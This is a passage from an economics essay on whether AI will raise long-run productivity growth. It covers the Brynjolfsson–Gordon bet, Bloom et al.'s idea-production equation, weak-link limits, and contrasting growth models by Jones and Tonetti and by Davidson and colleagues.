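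Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and are gaining a lot from it, while most have barely started and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. This is what the early part of a J-curve would look like inside companies. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 executives, who perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. The researchers attribute the gap to delayed output, but wishful thinking could also produce it, so executives' own accounts need some care.

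### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a $400 bet on the question, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet". Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. Furman's average of 2.1% covers roughly the first two-thirds of the period. If that figure holds up to revisions, Brynjolfsson will win if productivity grows by about 1.2% a year from now until the end of 2029. Gordon forecast that same rate in 2016 for the quarter-century to 2040, so even if he is right about the next three years, the bet would end close to a tie. In August 2026, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave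 Brynjolfsson a 66% chance, which looks a little low, but only 14 people had made forecasts.

A win for Brynjolfsson would count against Gordon's pessimism about productivity, but it would not show that AI caused the growth. Brynjolfsson built much of his lead before most firms had tried generative AI, and the outcome of the bet does not depend on the source of the growth.

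## Whether automating research would break the pattern

When Karpathy agreed that growth would stay at 2%, Patel objected that true AGI would differ from every earlier technology "because it's labor itself". He said startup founders always need more talented people, and he expects billions of artificial ones, inventing products and running companies, to raise growth far more than any single invention could. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, because they took over information processing that people used to do, and that growth carried on as before even though many jobs disappeared.

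If AI only replaced workers such as clerks and drivers, it would be like earlier labour-saving machines. Automating research may be different, because most economists think new ideas sustain long-run growth in output per person, and an AI that finds ideas could help build better AI. Whether this would break the pattern of steady 2% growth depends on why growth was steady.

### Why growth may have stayed near 2%

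One explanation for the pattern is that research kept getting harder while countries did more of it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, the amount that technology improves per unit of research effort, had fallen 41-fold. The paper's best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

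Rising research effort did not fully offset falling research productivity. Technological growth equals effort multiplied by research productivity, so these figures imply that growth fell by more than two-fifths, which fits Gordon's history better than perfectly steady growth would. Still, growth would have almost stopped if effort had stayed at its 1930s level.

A simple equation describes the balance. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort, then

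growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

If research effort grows at a fixed rate n, technology growth settles at λn/β. If technology grew faster than that, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the added effort could offset, and progress would slow. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 for the American economy, taking λ as 1. With those values, if effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by about 1.3% a year.

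On this account, an economy can't expect the 2% trend by default. Research effort can't outgrow the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. If growth in research effort slowed to 1% a year, technology would grow by only a third of a percent a year.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford and one of Bloom's co-authors, suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest great idea that lets the United States maintain 2% growth for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. It gives Karpathy a much better argument than slow diffusion does, because it explains how a technology could contribute a lot to growth without changing the overall rate.

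Machines have been automating research for a long time, which also supports Karpathy's view. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that many earlier inventions took over some of the work of finding ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, without changing long-run growth. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones explains how that could happen. Automation works like adding researchers, so a steady pace of it gives growth a steady boost, which the historical rate already includes. To raise growth above that rate, AI would have to automate the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines automated theirs.

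Patel answered that for most of history, a growing population meant more people having ideas, and that economic growth has been disappointing over the last fifty years as populations in the leading countries stopped growing. He said AI would in effect bring back population growth, so he expects R in the equation to take off. Karpathy said he understood the argument but didn't "intuitively feel" it.

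### When growth feeds on itself

So far, the growth rate of R has not depended on the level of technology, A. If AI can do research, R depends on A, because better chips and software let a company run more and better AI researchers. If R is proportional to A^k, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λk − β). That rate rises as technology improves if λk is greater than β, and falls if λk is smaller.

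If λ = 1, β = 3, k = 2 and the number of human researchers is fixed, growth is proportional to 1/A, so it halves every time technology doubles. If human research effort instead grows by 4% a year, growth settles at 4/(3 − 2), or 4% a year. This is three times the rate without AI, so AI permanently raises growth without making it explode.

If k is 4, the growth rate is proportional to A, so it doubles every time technology doubles. Starting from 1.3% a year, the first doubling of technology takes about 37 years, the second 19 and the third 9, and technology becomes infinite after 75 years. This is explosive growth, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. Physical limits would stop it well before infinity, but an economy could be past the threshold and still look quite ordinary for decades.

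The threshold also differs between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only about 0.2 for computer chips, because research productivity fell little relative to how much chips improved. The economy-wide figure of 3 would apply to an AI that sped up research in every field equally, but the figure might be much lower for an AI that mainly improved AI.

### Weak links

Ideas raise output only when people use them, and much of the work of applying them isn't research. When discussing radiologists with Karpathy, Patel himself said that if machines do 99% of a job, the last 1% becomes very valuable because it limits everything else. He said the wages of the people who do that last part should soar until a machine can do it too.

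Economists call such tasks weak links. More of the other tasks can't easily replace them, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. The elasticity of substitution measures how severe this limit is. At an elasticity of 1, firms and customers buy so much more of whatever gets cheaper that its share of spending doesn't fall. Below 1, its share shrinks. The elasticity for computing appears to be below 1. According to Jones, a phone now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of American value added has stayed below 5%.

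Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the economy consists of two equally important halves. If a and b are the output of each half relative to today, then

total output = 1 ÷ (½/a + ½/b)

When a and b both equal 1, total output is 1. If AI raises a without limit, the first term falls toward zero and total output rises toward 2. Producing unlimited amounts of half of everything therefore only doubles the total, as long as the number of people working on the other half stays the same.

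The size of that effect depends on how long it takes. If output doubles over 20 years, AI adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, well over twice what information technology contributed at its peak in 1995–2004. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If the displaced half of the workforce took up the other half's tasks and did them equally well, b would double too and total output would quadruple, adding about 7 points a year over the same period. Many displaced workers would do the new tasks less well, as an accountant might do electrical work, so the actual effect is probably between these two figures.

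Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a lower elasticity of 0.3, so weak links limit output even more. Unlimited software, which is about 2% of the economy, would then raise GDP by less than 1%. They put cognitive labour at a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by just under a fifth. Karpathy guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. If he is right, even an AI that does all of it would give a fairly modest one-off gain, at least until it started to improve everything else.

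The limit on growth disappears only if machines can eventually do every task, in which case nothing in the model stops growth from exploding. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as caring for an elderly patient with dementia overnight.

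Automating research may therefore not be enough without automating production too. A better house design is of little use if there aren't enough people to build the house.

### Two models with opposite answers

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, think the feedback from automating research can be strong enough to break the pattern. They model the economy as a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software speeds up chip design, and better chips then run more AI. Economic growth adds another loop, because a richer economy can pay for more research. In their model, growth explodes if the loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

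In one simulation, AI does all software research and other sectors are 5% automated. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, an outcome called a singularity.

The idea equation helps explain why software matters so much. If engineers make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so k is about 1 within software research. The loop can then explode on its own if λ is greater than β. That cannot realistically happen with the economy-wide β of 3, but it is quite possible if β for AI software is similar to the figure for chips.

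The six years begin only once AI can do all software research, and the simulation doesn't forecast when that will happen. Experiments could also become a bottleneck, since a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines got better at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving more tasks to machines that kept improving, rather than from improving machines at tasks they already did.

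In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises very slowly, reaching about 2.5% a year by 2075. In the January draft, output per person is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March version lowered the 2060 figure to 13%, and Jones's slides from May have 15%. The 2040 figure stayed at 4%, a gain too small to notice on a GDP chart in 2040.

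The historical estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had no data on which tasks firms had automated. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The economists with the best-known argument for slow growth also ran their model with machines everywhere improving as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that version, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in the May slides, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

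### What the disagreement comes down to

The March 2026 essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the divide largely to weak links, but they explain only part of it. Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity of 0.3 in two scenarios, yet growth is 2.5% in 2075 in one, while income becomes infinite before 2060 in the other. The scenarios differ in how fast machines improve, and therefore in how quickly they take over the remaining tasks.

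The models also differ in what they allow AI to automate first. Jones and Tonetti use a single process that automates research and ordinary production together, and they set β to 3 for all ideas. Their model can't produce an economy in which AI does all software research while people still do most other work. Davidson and colleagues start from that economy. If AI research is automated far ahead of other work, their set-up is more realistic, though they assume the full automation that Jones and Tonetti try to predict.

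In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak this summer, objects to the slow scenario on similar grounds. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker by about 2030. The blogger argues that the elasticity will not matter much once people are no longer the weak links, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show that AI has started to learn skills that transfer between tasks.

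This is a fair criticism of extrapolating from 1950, and AI's rapid progress on software tasks supports it. The argument is weaker when extended to robots, because the post mostly assumes that progress on physical tasks will follow the same curve and that only ordinary hardware engineering remains. Karpathy's "march of nines" with self-driving cars, in which each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as the last, is a reason to doubt that.

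Current growth rates favour the slow scenario. In the computer-industry version, growth starts at over 4% a year and passes 6% by 2030, while American productivity growth is still about 2%. But in the slow scenario, Jones and Tonetti find that an economy heading for full automation and one in which people keep 3% of tasks for ever look the same for the next 75 years, so a steady GDP curve can't show whether growth will eventually explode.

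### Published forecasts

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth differ by a factor of more than 200. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists one of 0.07 percentage points by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and one of 18 by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The two don't really contradict each other, because Korinek and Suh's figure is for a scenario in which AGI arrives, while Acemoglu's is for a decade of much more limited automation. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation with different readings of the evidence and got about 0.7 points without assuming anything like AGI.

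Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% growth lies between these extremes, and Moll has a bet on the question. At that rate, AI would double output relative to a 2% trend in roughly 23 to 35 years. The weak-links example gives a similar result if AI automates half of all tasks within a generation. Growth of 4 to 5% would therefore require AI to do much more than computers did, but it wouldn't require an intelligence explosion.

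Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he thinks growth could explode, "but slowly".

### Is AI already speeding up research?

AI is already speeding up research on AI. Karpathy's coding agent, for example, found a way to cut training time by 11%. Jones cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 beat every human candidate on the company's two-hour coding exam, although Anthropic set the exam and sells the model.

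A single 11% saving isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold AI research is on. The agent presumably found the easier improvements first. To estimate λk and β, someone would have to repeat the exercise with the improved model and see whether the next 11% saving took more work or less. If each round takes more work, AI research is getting harder faster than AI is getting better at it, and the gains will fade unless companies keep adding chips and people.

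Even a strong feedback loop inside AI companies might do little for research elsewhere. Training a model is unusually easy to automate because a computer can run the experiment and score the result within minutes. A drug company has to wait to see whether patients get better, and a battery maker has to build the battery. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. A rise in research productivity in fields like medicine, farming and materials, after decades of decline, would suggest that the gains were spreading beyond AI companies.
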